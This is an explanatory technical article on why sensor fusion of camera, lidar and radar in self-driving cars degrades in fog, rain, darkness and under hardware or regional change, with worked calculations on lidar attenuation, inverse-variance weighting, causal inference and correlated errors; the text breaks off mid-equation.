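# How multi-sensor perception in self-driving cars fails when the environment changes

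## What do a car's sensors measure, and what does a new environment change?

Self-driving cars, and ordinary cars that can steer and brake under a driver's supervision, continuously estimate where the road goes, what stands or moves on it, and how far away each thing is. Engineers call this task perception. Many of these cars carry several kinds of sensor, mostly cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar. Software merges their data into a single estimate, a process called sensor fusion. Each kind of data, such as images, laser points or radar returns, is called a modality.

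Neural networks now do much of the merging of sensor data. Engineers train them on recorded drives in which people have labeled the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and this training determines how strongly each type of sensor influences the result. A network trained this way is suited to the roads, weather and hardware in the recordings. In conditions that the recordings did not contain, it may rely too heavily on a sensor that has become less reliable, and the merged estimate can be worse than the estimate from one sensor alone.

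### Three ways of measuring a street

A camera is a passive sensor because it records light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls lidar and radar active sensors because they emit energy and measure what comes back. Camera images record colour and texture in detail, so software can use them to tell a red light from a green one, read a sign or follow lane paint. But a single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to infer it from the apparent size of familiar objects, from where they touch the road, or by comparing the views of two cameras.

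Lidar measures distance directly. The common type, time-of-flight lidar, emits a short pulse of near-infrared light and times the echo. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (Li, Duthon and colleagues, 2020) gives the distance as R = cΔt/2n, where c is the speed of light, Δt the delay and n the refractive index of the air, which is almost exactly 1. An echo from 50 m away arrives after a third of a microsecond. The Velodyne UltraPuck tested in the paper has a stated accuracy of 5 cm and a maximum range of 200 m for a surface that reflects 80% of the light. Thousands of readings in different directions form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on the visible surfaces. Lidar records no colour, its points thin out with distance, and the time-of-flight type does not measure speed. A more expensive type that varies the laser's frequency does measure speed, but Li and colleagues reported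 that it was not yet popular in cars.

Radar uses radio waves, in cars commonly at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. It measures distance and, from the Doppler shift of the echo, how fast an object is approaching or receding. Motion across the line of sight produces hardly any Doppler shift. Radar also measures direction poorly. TU Berlin's *Multi-Modal Fusion*, part of an online textbook, gives the example of a pedestrian 30 m away, half hidden by a parked car. Both fall into the same angular cell of the radar, so it can't separate them by position, but it can by the pedestrian's walking speed of 1.5 m/s. The camera adds the shape of a body above the car's roofline.

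### What weather, light and dirt do to them

Pandharipande and colleagues show side-by-side frames from one open dataset, recorded in sun, fog, rain and snow, and at night. Fog, rain and snow blur the camera images. Snowflakes fill the lidar frames with dense false points. The radar's own coarse resolution limits its frames, particularly at long distances. The table below adds low sun, dirt and standing water, with the entries for these conditions inferred from how each sensor works.

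| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls exponentially with distance | Echoes weaken; droplets return false near echoes | Almost no effect |
| Rain | Blur; drops on the lens | Weaker echoes, some stray ones; wet surfaces return less light | Small loss, larger in heavy rain |
| Snow | Blur; lane paint disappears | Flakes return false points | Little effect, unless snow cakes the cover |
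| Low sun | Glare saturates part of the image | Background light adds noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Little signal beyond lamps and headlights | No loss | No effect |
| Dirt on the sensor | Smeared or missing patches | Missing sectors, weaker echoes | Thin dirt does little; wet mud or ice weakens the signal |
| Standing water | Mirror images; depth unknown | Pulses glance away and leave gaps; depth unknown | Waves glance away; depth unknown |

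Rain weakens laser light less than fog does. *Optical Communication in Space* (2017), a survey of laser links through the atmosphere, attributes this to the size of raindrops, which measure between 0.1 and 10 mm, far more than the wavelength of the light. The survey places snow between rain and fog. Drop size has the opposite effect on radar. Fog droplets are a hundred or more times smaller than a 4 mm radio wave, so the wave passes them almost undisturbed, but a large raindrop is about as big as the wave, so a downpour disturbs radar more than fog does.

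Rain also darkens the surfaces of objects, because a film of water weakens their diffuse reflection. Li and colleagues list this as a second cause of lost lidar range, separate from the effects of anything in the air. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), a method for simulating bad weather on lidar data, is based on the same two effects in rain, snow and fog. The signal is weaker relative to the noise, and randomly placed drops scatter light back to the sensor.

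Standing water can affect the sensors even when the air is clear. A still puddle acts as a mirror, so the camera records a reflection of the sky or the car ahead, and most of the lidar and radar energy bounces forward, away from the sensor. None of the three sensors measures the water's depth, so a shallow film and a flooded dip can produce much the same readings.

### Lidar in fog, worked through

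Fog is the condition whose effect on lidar researchers have described most exactly. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, took the standard equation for a lidar pulse and compared its result with and without fog. For a solid object at distance R, the power received in fog equals the clear-weather power multiplied by

exp(−2aR).

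Here a is the attenuation coefficient, the rate per metre at which the fog removes light. The loss is exponential because each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. The factor of 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the fog twice, out and back.

The coefficient a can be calculated from the visibility V in a weather report. Visibility is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against a bright background drops to a small threshold, often 2%. Setting exp(−aV) = 0.02 gives a = ln 50 / V, or about 3.9/V. In dense fog with 50 m visibility, a is about 0.078 per metre. Light travels 100 m to a car 50 m ahead and back, so the share that survives is exp(−7.8), or about 0.0004. With 10 km visibility, the share for the same car is 0.96. For an object 10 m away in the dense fog, about a fifth of the light survives the round trip, so fog shortens a lidar's range before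 it blocks detection entirely.

A figure from laser communication supports the size of this loss. *Optical Communication in Space* gives attenuation of more than 350 decibels per kilometre when visibility is below 50 m. Every 10 decibels reduces the light by a factor of ten, so the 100 m round trip loses at least 35 decibels and leaves at most about 0.0003 of the light.

The figure of 0.0004 depends on two approximations. The first is the threshold. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset with graded fog, uses a 5% threshold, which makes the coefficient 3.0/V and the surviving share of light 0.0025. This change of convention raises the estimated share about sixfold, but the loss is still more than 99%.

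The second approximation is to treat the lidar's light as if it were green. Meteorologists define visibility for green light at 550 nanometres, where the human eye is most sensitive, while car lidars mostly work near 905. The usual correction multiplies the coefficient by (wavelength/550) raised to the power −p. In thick fog, where the loss is greatest, the visible-light value carries over unchanged under the commonly used Kim model, because p is zero when visibility is under 500 m, according to *A Review on Practical Challenges of Aerial Quantum Communication* (2023). The correction matters in clear air. In *Adaptive inversion algorithm for 1.5 μm visibility lidar*, Shang, Xia and colleagues (2017) ran a green and an infrared lidar side by side in the Chinese city of Hefei and always measured higher attenuation for the green one. Their infrared wavelength was longer than a car lidar's, but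 the same effect probably makes the 0.96 for a clear day a little too low.

A stronger laser would do little to make up for the fog, because the light weakens exponentially with distance. At 50 m visibility, ten times the power would extend its reach by at most 15 m. Eye-safety rules also limit the power, as Li and colleagues point out.

Chamber tests confirm that lidar's range in fog is short. In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) set up four lidars from two makers in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. A person holding a board that reflected 90% of the light walked away from the sensors until they registered no points on it. When visibility was below 40 m, the lidars detected the board only at distances well under 25 m, which the researchers judged too short for an emergency stop. The board was also a nearly ideal target; dark clothing reflects far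 less light. The sensors date from the late 2010s, and better receivers have surely extended the range since, but fog still weakens the signal exponentially with distance.

#### Echoes from the fog itself

Fog also scatters some of the lidar's light back towards the sensor. Because the nearest droplets are only a few metres away, their combined echo can be strong. Hahner and colleagues model the received signal as the sum of a sharp peak from the solid object and a broad hump from the fog in front of it. If the hump is higher than the peak, the lidar reports the position of the hump. In one of their examples, the echo from the fog is stronger than the echo from a solid object 30 m away, so the sensor returns a point at close range, where there is only fog.

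Fog therefore biases the sensor's distance readings as well as removing some of them. Lost echoes only leave gaps in the point cloud, but an echo from fog adds a distance reading that is too short. Averaging more readings does not remove this bias, because averaging cancels only errors that scatter evenly around the true distance.

Where the false points appear also depends on the layout of the street. In a real foggy scene that Hahner and colleagues show, a hillside rises on the left of the road and open land lies behind a guardrail on the right. The left side has almost no false points because the hill is close enough that its echo is stronger than the fog's, while the right side is full of them. Some lidars can report the last echo of each pulse along with the strongest. In the chamber, the last echoes matched the clear-weather scene better, but in the real foggy recordings they still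 include many false points. Bijelic and colleagues describe a cloud of clutter around the car, and filtering it out reduces resolution.

The strength of the fog's own echo is less certain than the attenuation. Hahner and colleagues set it with a fixed formula, 0.046 divided by the visibility. Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* that visibility alone cannot determine the echo, because two fogs with the same visibility can have droplets of different sizes. They computed the scattering from the droplet sizes instead and got 0.0202 for a strong sea-type fog, about eighteen times the 0.0011 that the fixed formula gives. The comparison is imperfect because they assume a visibility of 40 m, while the attenuation they calculate for that fog would normally correspond to 100 m or more. Even so, the echo in simulated fog, which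 is what creates phantom objects, may be much weaker or stronger than in real fog.

### Sensors that fail together

People often justify using several sensors on the grounds that the sensors fail independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss one object in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both miss the same object only once in ten thousand. This calculation is wrong when the same cause produces both misses. If all the misses happen in the same dense fog and on the same objects, the pair misses one object in a hundred, no better than either sensor alone.

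Dense fog is one such common cause. Panwar and colleagues generate the fog in their camera images with Koschmieder's law, I = Jt + A(1 − t), where J is the brightness of a point in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t = exp(−ad) is the share of light that survives the distance d. As t shrinks, every object fades towards the same grey. The lidar equation has a similar exponential with the same coefficient a, but the lidar's light crosses the distance twice and the camera's only once. Thicker fog therefore degrades both sensors at once, and no method of combining the images and the point cloud can, from those data alone, recover a pedestrian who has left almost no trace in either.

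Fog affects radar much less than the other two sensors because radar's 4 mm waves are orders of magnitude longer than a fog droplet is wide. For that reason, Panwar and colleagues add no fog effects to the radar data in their dataset. A car with all three sensors therefore still has one good source of data in fog, but radar measures direction and shape less well than the other two.

Darkness removes much of the camera's signal but leaves the lidar intact. This is a one-sided shift, meaning a change that degrades one modality and spares another. Low sun and mud on a single lens are also one-sided shifts. Fusion can help most in these cases because a good source remains, but it can also do the most damage if the system keeps relying on the bad one.

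### Where the data come together

Designers can combine the modalities at three points in the processing, and the choice affects what happens when one of them goes bad.

Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data before the network processes them. A program might project each lidar point onto the camera image and attach the point's distance to the pixel there, so that the network receives colour and distance together. This keeps the most information but requires the most exact alignment in space and time. According to TU Berlin, cameras deliver about 30 images a second and lidars 10 to 20 scans, so a car at motorway speed (30 m/s) travels 1.5 to 3 m between lidar scans.

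In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system combines only the resulting lists of objects. One list might include a car 42 m ahead, and another something moving at 41 m. If a camera stops working, the other lists remain valid. However, late fusion can't combine faint evidence from different sensors. If an object's shape is too vague for the camera's detector and its cluster of points is too thin for the lidar's, both detectors discard the evidence before the system can match it.

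Most current designs do something in between, which engineers call mid-level or feature fusion. A separate network for each type of sensor turns its data into features, which are grids of numbers that encode things like edges, surfaces and likely object parts. Another network then combines the grids and finds the objects. According to *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2025), this design tolerates misalignment better than raw-data fusion and allows the system to fall back on one sensor's data when another's is missing or degraded. Whether a given network does so depends on its training.

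Features from different sensors need a common frame before the network can combine them. In bird's-eye-view (BEV) fusion, the usual choice, that frame is a map of the ground seen from above. Lidar points already have three-dimensional positions, so the software sorts them into small cells and flattens the cells onto the map. Radar returns include a distance and a direction, which also fix a place on the map. Camera images have no depth, so a network estimates how far away each part of the picture is and places its features at that distance. The last stages of the network then process the aligned maps together. The placement of camera features therefore depends on a learned estimate of distance. If fog or an unfamiliar object makes that estimate wrong, even correct camera features land in the wrong place, next to lidar features that belong to something else.

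TU Berlin's chapter includes a theorem that seems to rule out the whole problem. Write x for the true scene and z₁ and z₂ for the readings of two sensors. The information that both readings together carry about the scene is at least as large as the information in either one:

I(x; z₁, z₂) ≥ max{ I(x; z₁), I(x; z₂) }.

An ideal observer knows how likely each reading is under the current conditions, so it can ignore a useless one. For such an observer, the chapter is mathematically right that "fusion can never hurt". A trained network is fitted only to its training conditions, so in a new environment it may rely on a reading it should ignore. The theorem limits what information the data contain, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will use that information well. When fusion does hurt, the fault lies in the sensor weights, which set how much each modality influences the result.

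### Kinds of change

A difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use is a distributional shift. The word "distribution" refers to how often each combination of scene and sensor reading occurs. One can split that into two factors,

p(x, z) = p(x) · p(z | x),

where p(x) says how common a scene x is, and p(z | x) says which readings z the sensors produce when they face it. Either factor can change, and the consequences differ.

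Changes in weather and light mostly make the sensors' readings of the same street weaker, noisier or biased. Some information is missing from the readings entirely, so even a perfect network would do worse than on a clear day.

Changing the sensor hardware also changes the second factor, though people often don't think of this as a new environment. Bijelic and colleagues tested two generations of one lidar, the Velodyne HDL-64 S2 and S3, with the same specifications. The newer unit scanned more evenly and gave steadier values for the brightness of each echo. Manufacturers compute that brightness by proprietary methods, and values from different brands are not comparable. A network that has learned to recognise number plates by their bright echoes therefore receives different values for the same plate after a change of supplier. Vibration, temperature changes and minor bumps also turn sensors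 slightly on their mounts. One degree of rotation shifts the measured position of an object 30 m away by about half a metre, which is enough to match a radar return with the wrong part of the camera image.

A new place changes the first factor, the mix of scenes the car meets, even if the sensors work perfectly. Traffic may drive on the other side of the road, roundabouts may replace crossroads, signs may have other shapes and colours, lorries may be longer and cars narrower. Vehicle size alone can cause errors in distances estimated from camera images. Suppose a network has learned that cars are 1.8 m wide and judges distance by how wide they look. It will place a 1.6 m wide car at about 56 m when the car is only 50 m away, and overestimating the distance is dangerous. Lidar correctly measures the distance to the nearest surface, but it reaches only the sides of a vehicle that face it, so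 the network estimates the hidden length from vehicles it learned about elsewhere.

A new environment can also present objects or events that the training data lack altogether, such as an overturned trailer or a person in a costume. FogDrive has nearly 133,000 frames of simulated traffic but no annotated pedestrians, motorcycles or bicycles, which were outside its scope. That is reasonable for a study of fog, but a detector trained only on FogDrive would have no category for a person. Having few examples of an object is nearly as bad as having none. Hahner and colleagues tested their detectors on a set of real dense-fog recordings with 1,186 cars and 28 cyclists, and they attribute the detectors' generally lower scores on cyclists to how few of them the dataset holds.

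Conditions on real roads seldom change one at a time. Panwar and colleagues use simulation because real fog arrives together with different light and traffic, so a drop in accuracy on foggy recordings has several possible causes. The same problem makes crashes in bad weather hard to explain.

### Where a system should work, and who is watching

Manufacturers specify an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, light and speeds in which a driving system is meant to work, for example divided motorways by day without heavy rain. The ODD need not match the conditions that the training data cover. It may include a kind of road that hardly appears in the recordings. Its boundaries may also be vague. Li and colleagues mention that meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 m, while a French road standard sets the limit at 400 m. A car can check for "no fog" only if someone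 has chosen a limit and the car has some way of measuring visibility against it.

The consequences of a perception error depend on who is responsible for catching it. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and take over when it goes wrong. A driverless car can use the same sensors and much of the same software, but no human is responsible for watching the road, so the car has to cope with its own errors or notice them and stop. If a driver-assistance system misses a pedestrian, the supervising driver can still brake, and may also have failed if the car doesn't stop.

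Researchers usually measure how well perception works with mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that missed objects and false alarms both lower. A detector outputs boxes around supposed objects, each with a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a box marked by a person. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the precision for one class of object, averaged over many levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes.

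Scoring details vary between studies. Hahner and colleagues average over 40 recall levels and three classes, and they require the shared volume of the two boxes to be at least half of their combined volume for cars but only a quarter for cyclists and pedestrians. A stricter overlap rule would lower every score even if the detector didn't change, so scores can be compared fairly only within one test. In their test, one lidar detector trained in clear weather scored 77 for cars in clear conditions and 46 in dense fog. Such a score is an average over thousands of objects, most of which pose no threat to anyone. Within a class, missing a car parked 60 m away on a side street lowers the score as much as missing the one stopped 10 m ahead.

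## How much should each sensor count when conditions change?

Judging whether a trained network relies too heavily on a failing sensor requires a standard for how much that sensor should count. For simple measurements, statistics says that each reading should count in proportion to its reliability, which is the inverse of the variance of the sensor's error. If the sensor is right on average, the variance is its average squared error. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, gives a typical error in metres. Driving networks do not apply this rule explicitly, but their behaviour can be compared with it.

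### Deriving the weights

Suppose a camera and a lidar both measure the distance to the car ahead. Write z₁ and σ₁ for the camera's reading and its typical error, and z₂ and σ₂ for the lidar's. A weighted average of the two is

x̂ = w·z₁ + (1 − w)·z₂,

where w is the camera's sensor weight. Since the weights add up to 1, the average has no bias as long as neither reading has one. If the two errors are also independent, the variance of the average is

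w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂². Solving for w gives

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Each sensor's weight is therefore its share of the total reliability. Statisticians call this method inverse-variance weighting. Substituting these weights into the variance formula shows that the reliability of the fused estimate is the sum of the two sensors' reliabilities, so the fused estimate is always at least as good as the better sensor. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011) explain in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* that no other unbiased method has a lower variance if the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve.

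The guarantee holds only if both sensors measure the same thing, neither is biased, their errors are independent, and the designer or the software has each sensor's current variance. A new environment can violate any of these conditions.

### When fog arrives

If the camera's typical error is 1.0 m and the lidar's is 0.5 m, their reliabilities are 1 and 4, so their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The fused variance is 1/5, which gives a typical error of 0.45 m, slightly better than the lidar alone.

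Now suppose fog raises the lidar's error to 3.0 m. Real fog would degrade the camera too, but for simplicity we keep its error at 1.0 m. With the old weights, the fused variance is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 9 = 5.8, so the typical error is 2.4 m, which is worse than using the camera alone. Inverse-variance weighting with the new errors gives the camera a weight of 0.9 and the lidar 0.1, for a fused error of 0.95 m. This is slightly better than the camera alone, so even a very poor lidar helps if it is weighted correctly.

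| Lidar error | Fused error, old weights | Fused error, updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.82 m | 0.71 m |
| 2.0 m | 1.61 m | 0.89 m |
| 3.0 m | 2.41 m | 0.95 m |

The weights don't have to be exact. When the lidar's error doubles to 1.0 m, the old weights add only 11 cm of error compared with the best possible weights, and the fused estimate is still more accurate than either sensor alone. It becomes worse than the camera alone only when the lidar's error passes about 1.2 m. Beyond that, the fused estimate's error grows almost in proportion to the lidar's.

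With the old weights and variances, the system also understates its own error by a factor of about five, reporting a typical error of 0.45 m when the real one is 2.4 m. Suppose the braking software allows for two standard deviations either way, about 0.9 m. If the errors follow the normal curve, that margin should include the true distance 95% of the time, but in the fog it does so only about 29% of the time.

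*Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) criticises an earlier method that estimates each source's credibility but treats it as constant. The method therefore cannot adjust when a sensor's reliability changes with the situation.

#### A reading that is wrong on average

Fog echoes can also bias a lidar towards short distances. If the car ahead is 50 m away and the lidar reads 10 m short, the old weights move the fused estimate by 0.8 × 10 = 8 m, to 42 m. A short reading causes needless braking. A bias of the same size in the other direction would make the car ahead seem 8 m farther away than it is, which is dangerous.

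Measuring the lidar's scatter might not reveal the bias. If the fog returns a steady echo, successive readings agree closely, the measured variance stays low, and the formula keeps giving the lidar most of the weight. The disagreement with the camera is a better clue. With typical errors of 1.0 and 0.5 m, the two readings should usually differ by about 1.1 m, and a gap of 10 m is about nine times that. The inverse-variance formula does not use this gap, so it gives the same weights and reported error whether or not the sensors agree.

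### Why a bad channel can gain influence

In *Robust Sensor Fusion*, Movellan and Mineiro (1998) named the cases where a combined system does worse than one of its parts "catastrophic fusion". They studied computers that recognise speech from sound and lip movements, where a car radio can spoil the sound and an object in front of the mouth can spoil the picture.

Their recogniser compares the incoming data with a stored pattern for each word. In the standard version, the evidence against a word is the squared distance between the data and the pattern, divided by a fixed noise variance, which makes corrupted data more influential. For example, if two words have patterns at 0 and 1 on a line, data at 10 has squared distances of 100 and 81, a difference of 19 in favour of the second word. If further corruption moves the data to 100, the difference grows to 199, although data so far from both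 patterns hardly helps to tell the words apart. A strongly corrupted video signal can therefore outweigh a good audio signal.

Movellan and Mineiro's remedy is to estimate the noise separately for each candidate word, based on how badly the data fit that word. This replaces the squared distance with its logarithm. For the same two data points, the difference between the words shrinks from 0.21 to 0.02, so the corrupted channel loses its influence. They simulated a choice between two words 10,000 times at each level of corruption. When each channel supplied 100 numbers, the revised method never did worse than the best possible system using sound alone. With only two numbers per channel, it still withstood corruption better than the standard method. A hundred numbers probably contain more evidence about their own noise than two do, and by the same reasoning a whole image or point cloud contains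 more evidence about its quality than one distance reading.

Current driving networks show the same failure. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that when networks label whole scenes from lidar and camera data, adding corrupted data from another sensor can give worse results than using one sound sensor alone. Sensor faults and calibration drift lower leading methods' quality scores on this task by 5 to 16 points.

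### People shift weight between their senses

In a 2002 *Nature* paper, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people reweight their senses according to the formula. Four people judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, felt it between finger and thumb through devices that simulated its surface, or did both. Each trial presented two bars for a second each, and the participant chose the taller one. To make vision less reliable, the experimenters shifted the dots randomly in depth, over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 30 mm by which the bar stood out from its background.

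Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. People could reliably tell two bars apart by touch when their heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of 4% without noise and 20% with the most noise. These thresholds are proportional to the typical error of each sense, so the formula gives vision a predicted weight of about 0.82 with clear dots and about 0.15 with the noisiest ones.

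The participants then saw and felt the bar together, and in some trials the seen and felt heights secretly differed by up to 6 mm. The experimenters worked out how much each sense had counted by finding which ordinary bar seemed equally tall. As the noise increased, the measured weights moved from vision towards touch and stayed close to the predictions. With both senses, people also distinguished heights about as finely as the formula predicts.

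The noise level changed unpredictably between trials, so the participants must have set their weights during the one second they had to examine each bar, without being told whether their answers were right. Ernst and Banks suggest that the brain could do this without calculating any variances. If different groups of neurons respond most strongly to different heights, a clear image produces a sharp peak of activity around one height, while a noisy image produces a broad, low peak. Multiplying the activity for sight by the activity for touch then gives a peak closer to the sharper of the two. A car's network could in principle do something similar if its features became vaguer as a sensor got worse, but a fog echo that produced a sharp peak at the wrong distance could still mislead it.

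### One source or two?

The seen and felt heights in that experiment never differed by more than 11%. Averaging makes less sense when the gap is large. Landy and colleagues give the example of a surface where the difference between the two eyes' views indicates that it is upright, but the texture indicates a tilt of 60°. If both cues are equally reliable, the formula gives 30°, which neither cue supports. Statisticians often discard the value that differs most from the rest, but with two cues there is no majority to show which one is the outlier.

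In causal inference, the observer first estimates how likely two signals are to have the same source, and combines them only to that extent. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues tested this idea with flashes and bursts of noise in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007). Each lasted 35 milliseconds and came from one of five directions between 10° left and 10° right. Nineteen students reported where they saw the flash and where they heard the sound.

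In the model, the probability of one source follows from Bayes' rule:

P = p·L₁ / (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₂).

Here p is the probability of a common source before any signal arrives, L₁ is how likely the two readings are if they share a source, and L₂ is how likely they are if they don't. The observer's final estimate is P times the fused estimate plus (1 − P) times the estimate from one sense alone. Inverse-variance weighting is the special case in which P is always 1.

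The model accounted for 97% of the variation in the students' responses with only four adjustable numbers. A model that always fuses, which psychologists call forced fusion, accounted for 56%. The students' typical error was about 2° for sight and 9° for sound, so forced fusion would have moved the perceived sound about 95% of the way to the flash. The actual shifts were far smaller. The students behaved as if they assumed beforehand a probability of only 0.28 that the flash and the sound had a common source. The further apart the flash and the sound were, the less the flash influenced where the students heard the sound. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of this research, describes the change from combining to separating as gradual, with partial combination at intermediate distances.

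Brain scans suggest that people keep the separate estimates available. Rohe and Noppeney (2015) report in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* that the visual and auditory areas each hold their own estimate of location, the next stage holds a fused estimate, and a later stage performs the causal inference.

#### Why a car needs both abilities

We can apply the same rule to the camera and lidar in clear air, where their errors are 1.0 and 0.5 m. We assume a 90% prior probability that the two readings come from the same object, and that readings from different objects can differ by up to 50 m in either direction, with all differences equally likely. If the readings differ by 2 m, the probability that they come from the same object is 98%. It drops to 35% at 4 m and is practically zero at 10 m. If the camera reads 50 m and the lidar reads 46 m,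 the estimate for the object in the camera image is 48.9 m, much closer to the camera's reading than the 46.8 m from plain fusion. A 10 m fog echo now has practically no effect on the estimate.

This calculation also depends on current variances. When fog raises the lidar's error to 3.0 m, a gap of 4 m is no longer unusual, and the probability of one object should be 98% instead of 35%. Software that still used the old error would tend to report two objects where there is one car. Fog also changes the starting probability because more of the lidar's points come from droplets. Körding and colleagues kept this probability constant in their experiment, but say that outside the laboratory it would depend on context, delays between the signals and many other factors.

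Conversely, software that only updated its weights would still merge a steady fog echo with the car behind the fog. The software therefore has to both update its weights and check whether the readings have the same source. Even when it finds that the sources differ, the nearer lidar reading could come from fog or from a cyclist, so software that discards that reading may be ignoring a cyclist.

### Where people fall short of the ideal

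People often depart from the formula, even in laboratory tasks simple enough for it to apply. In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) asked 36 participants to locate sounds and flashes. Combining the senses reduced the variance of their judgments as predicted, but the participants gave vision significantly more weight than its reliability justified. People may keep giving extra weight to a sense they normally trust when it deserves less, which is the same kind of error as the car's old weights. This result deserves at least as much confidence as Ernst and Banks's classic one, because the study had nine times as many participants and its method and analysis were registered in advance.

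Combining senses can also help less than the formula predicts, as Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019) found in *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* when participants judged the rate and location of lights and sounds. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, people judged the direction of their own movement from sight and the sense of balance, and could answer whenever they liked. Nobody did significantly better with both senses than with the better one alone. When the visual motion was clearest, all but one did significantly worse than with sight alone. By the usual measure, this is catastrophic fusion in people. But that measure doesn't account for response time, and people who answer sooner have gathered less evidence, so their decisions may still be optimal, as the title claims.

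Evidence on causal inference is mixed too. Earlier studies of self-motion suggested that people combine sight and bodily sensation however much the two conflict. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Heading Estimation* (de Winkel, Katliar and Bülthoff, 2017) tested a wider variety of movements and found that people take the conflict into account, and seem to tolerate less of it when the motion lasts longer.

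When people seem to combine signals poorly, the fault may sometimes lie in the prediction they are compared with. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* points out that a person who combines signals perfectly can still depart from the usual prediction if the noise is not normally distributed. Landy and colleagues add that a flat computer screen gives unintended cues that it is flat, such as the focus of the eye, which experimenters often leave out of their calculations. Human perception shows that rapid reweighting is possible, but the mathematical ideal is a better standard for a car than human performance.

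### Errors with a shared cause

Correlated errors cause a different problem, because the formula counts the same evidence twice. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the example of fusing an estimate with an exact copy of itself. The estimate stays the same, but the reported variance halves without any new measurement. If two systems repeatedly exchange and fuse their estimates this way, the reported error keeps shrinking.

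Sensors on one car can share errors for ordinary reasons. If data from both reach the software 0.05 seconds late while the car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 m/s, both readings overstate the distance by 1 m. When such delays vary, the two errors rise and fall together. Let ρ be their correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always move in step. The best camera weight becomes

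w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

In the clear-weather example, a correlation of 0.5 makes this zero, so the camera adds nothing to the lidar's distance. The usual weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give an error of 0.53 m, slightly worse than the lidar alone, but the system would still report 0.45 m. A new environment can therefore make fusion less accurate than a single sensor just by making the sensors' errors more correlated, even if each sensor remains as accurate as before.

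The corrected formula requires the correlation, which is seldom known, and a cautious guess does not make the formula safe. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) explains that such formulas guarantee a reliable error estimate only when the correlation used is exact.

Covariance intersection is a more cautious method, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends when the correlation is unknown. It multiplies one sensor's reliability by a number ω between 0 and 1 and the other's by 1 − ω before adding them, so it never counts both in full. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1.

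For a single number such as distance, the best choice of ω selects the sensor with the smaller reported error. Covariance intersection is more useful when sensors are good at different things. Suppose a camera's typical error is 2 m in distance and 0.2 m sideways, and a radar's is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of 0.28 m in both directions, compared with 0.20 m if the errors were certainly independent. In return for this small loss of accuracy, it protects against any correlation between the sensors' errors, provided that each sensor's reported variance is large enough. If fog has raised the lidar's error to 3.0 m and the software still uses 0.5 m, covariance intersection gives the lidar all the weight in the distance example. The error is then 3.0 m, which is worse than the 2.4 m from the old weights.

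## Why do networks learn to combine sensors in ways that fail elsewhere?

Nobody tells a fusion network how reliable its sensors are. The network acquires its sensor weights in training, when software adjusts millions of parameters to reduce the average error on the recorded drives:

minimise (1/N) Σ L(f(x₁, x₂), y).

For each of the N recorded moments, x₁ is the lidar data, x₂ is the camera data, and y is the true state of the labeled objects. The network outputs f(x₁, x₂), and the loss L adds up how far these outputs are from y over all N moments. The software repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss (the gradient) and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The network therefore comes to rely on whichever sensor predicts the labels best in the recordings. A condition that makes up 2% of the recordings contributes about 2% of the terms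 in the sum.

The earlier distance example, with a camera error of 1.0 m and a lidar error of 0.5 m in clear air and 3.0 m in fog, shows the effect of this average. Suppose the network has one adjustable number, the camera's weight, which training on clear days alone would set to 0.2. If 2% of the recordings are foggy, the lidar's average variance rises from 0.25 to 0.425, and the best single weight for the camera becomes 0.425/1.425, or 0.30. In fog, this weight gives an error of 2.1 m, still twice that of the camera alone. Fog would have to fill 43% of the recordings before the learned weight did no worse in fog than the camera alone, and the error on clear days would then rise from 0.45 m to 0.81 m. Adding foggy recordings lowers the error in fog but raises it on clear days, so the network needs weights that change with the input to do well in both conditions.

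### Fixed weights and weights that depend on the input

The simplest way to merge two sets of features is concatenation, which stacks the camera's numbers on top of the lidar's in every cell of the map. The next layer then calculates

h = W₁F₁ + W₂F₂ + b,

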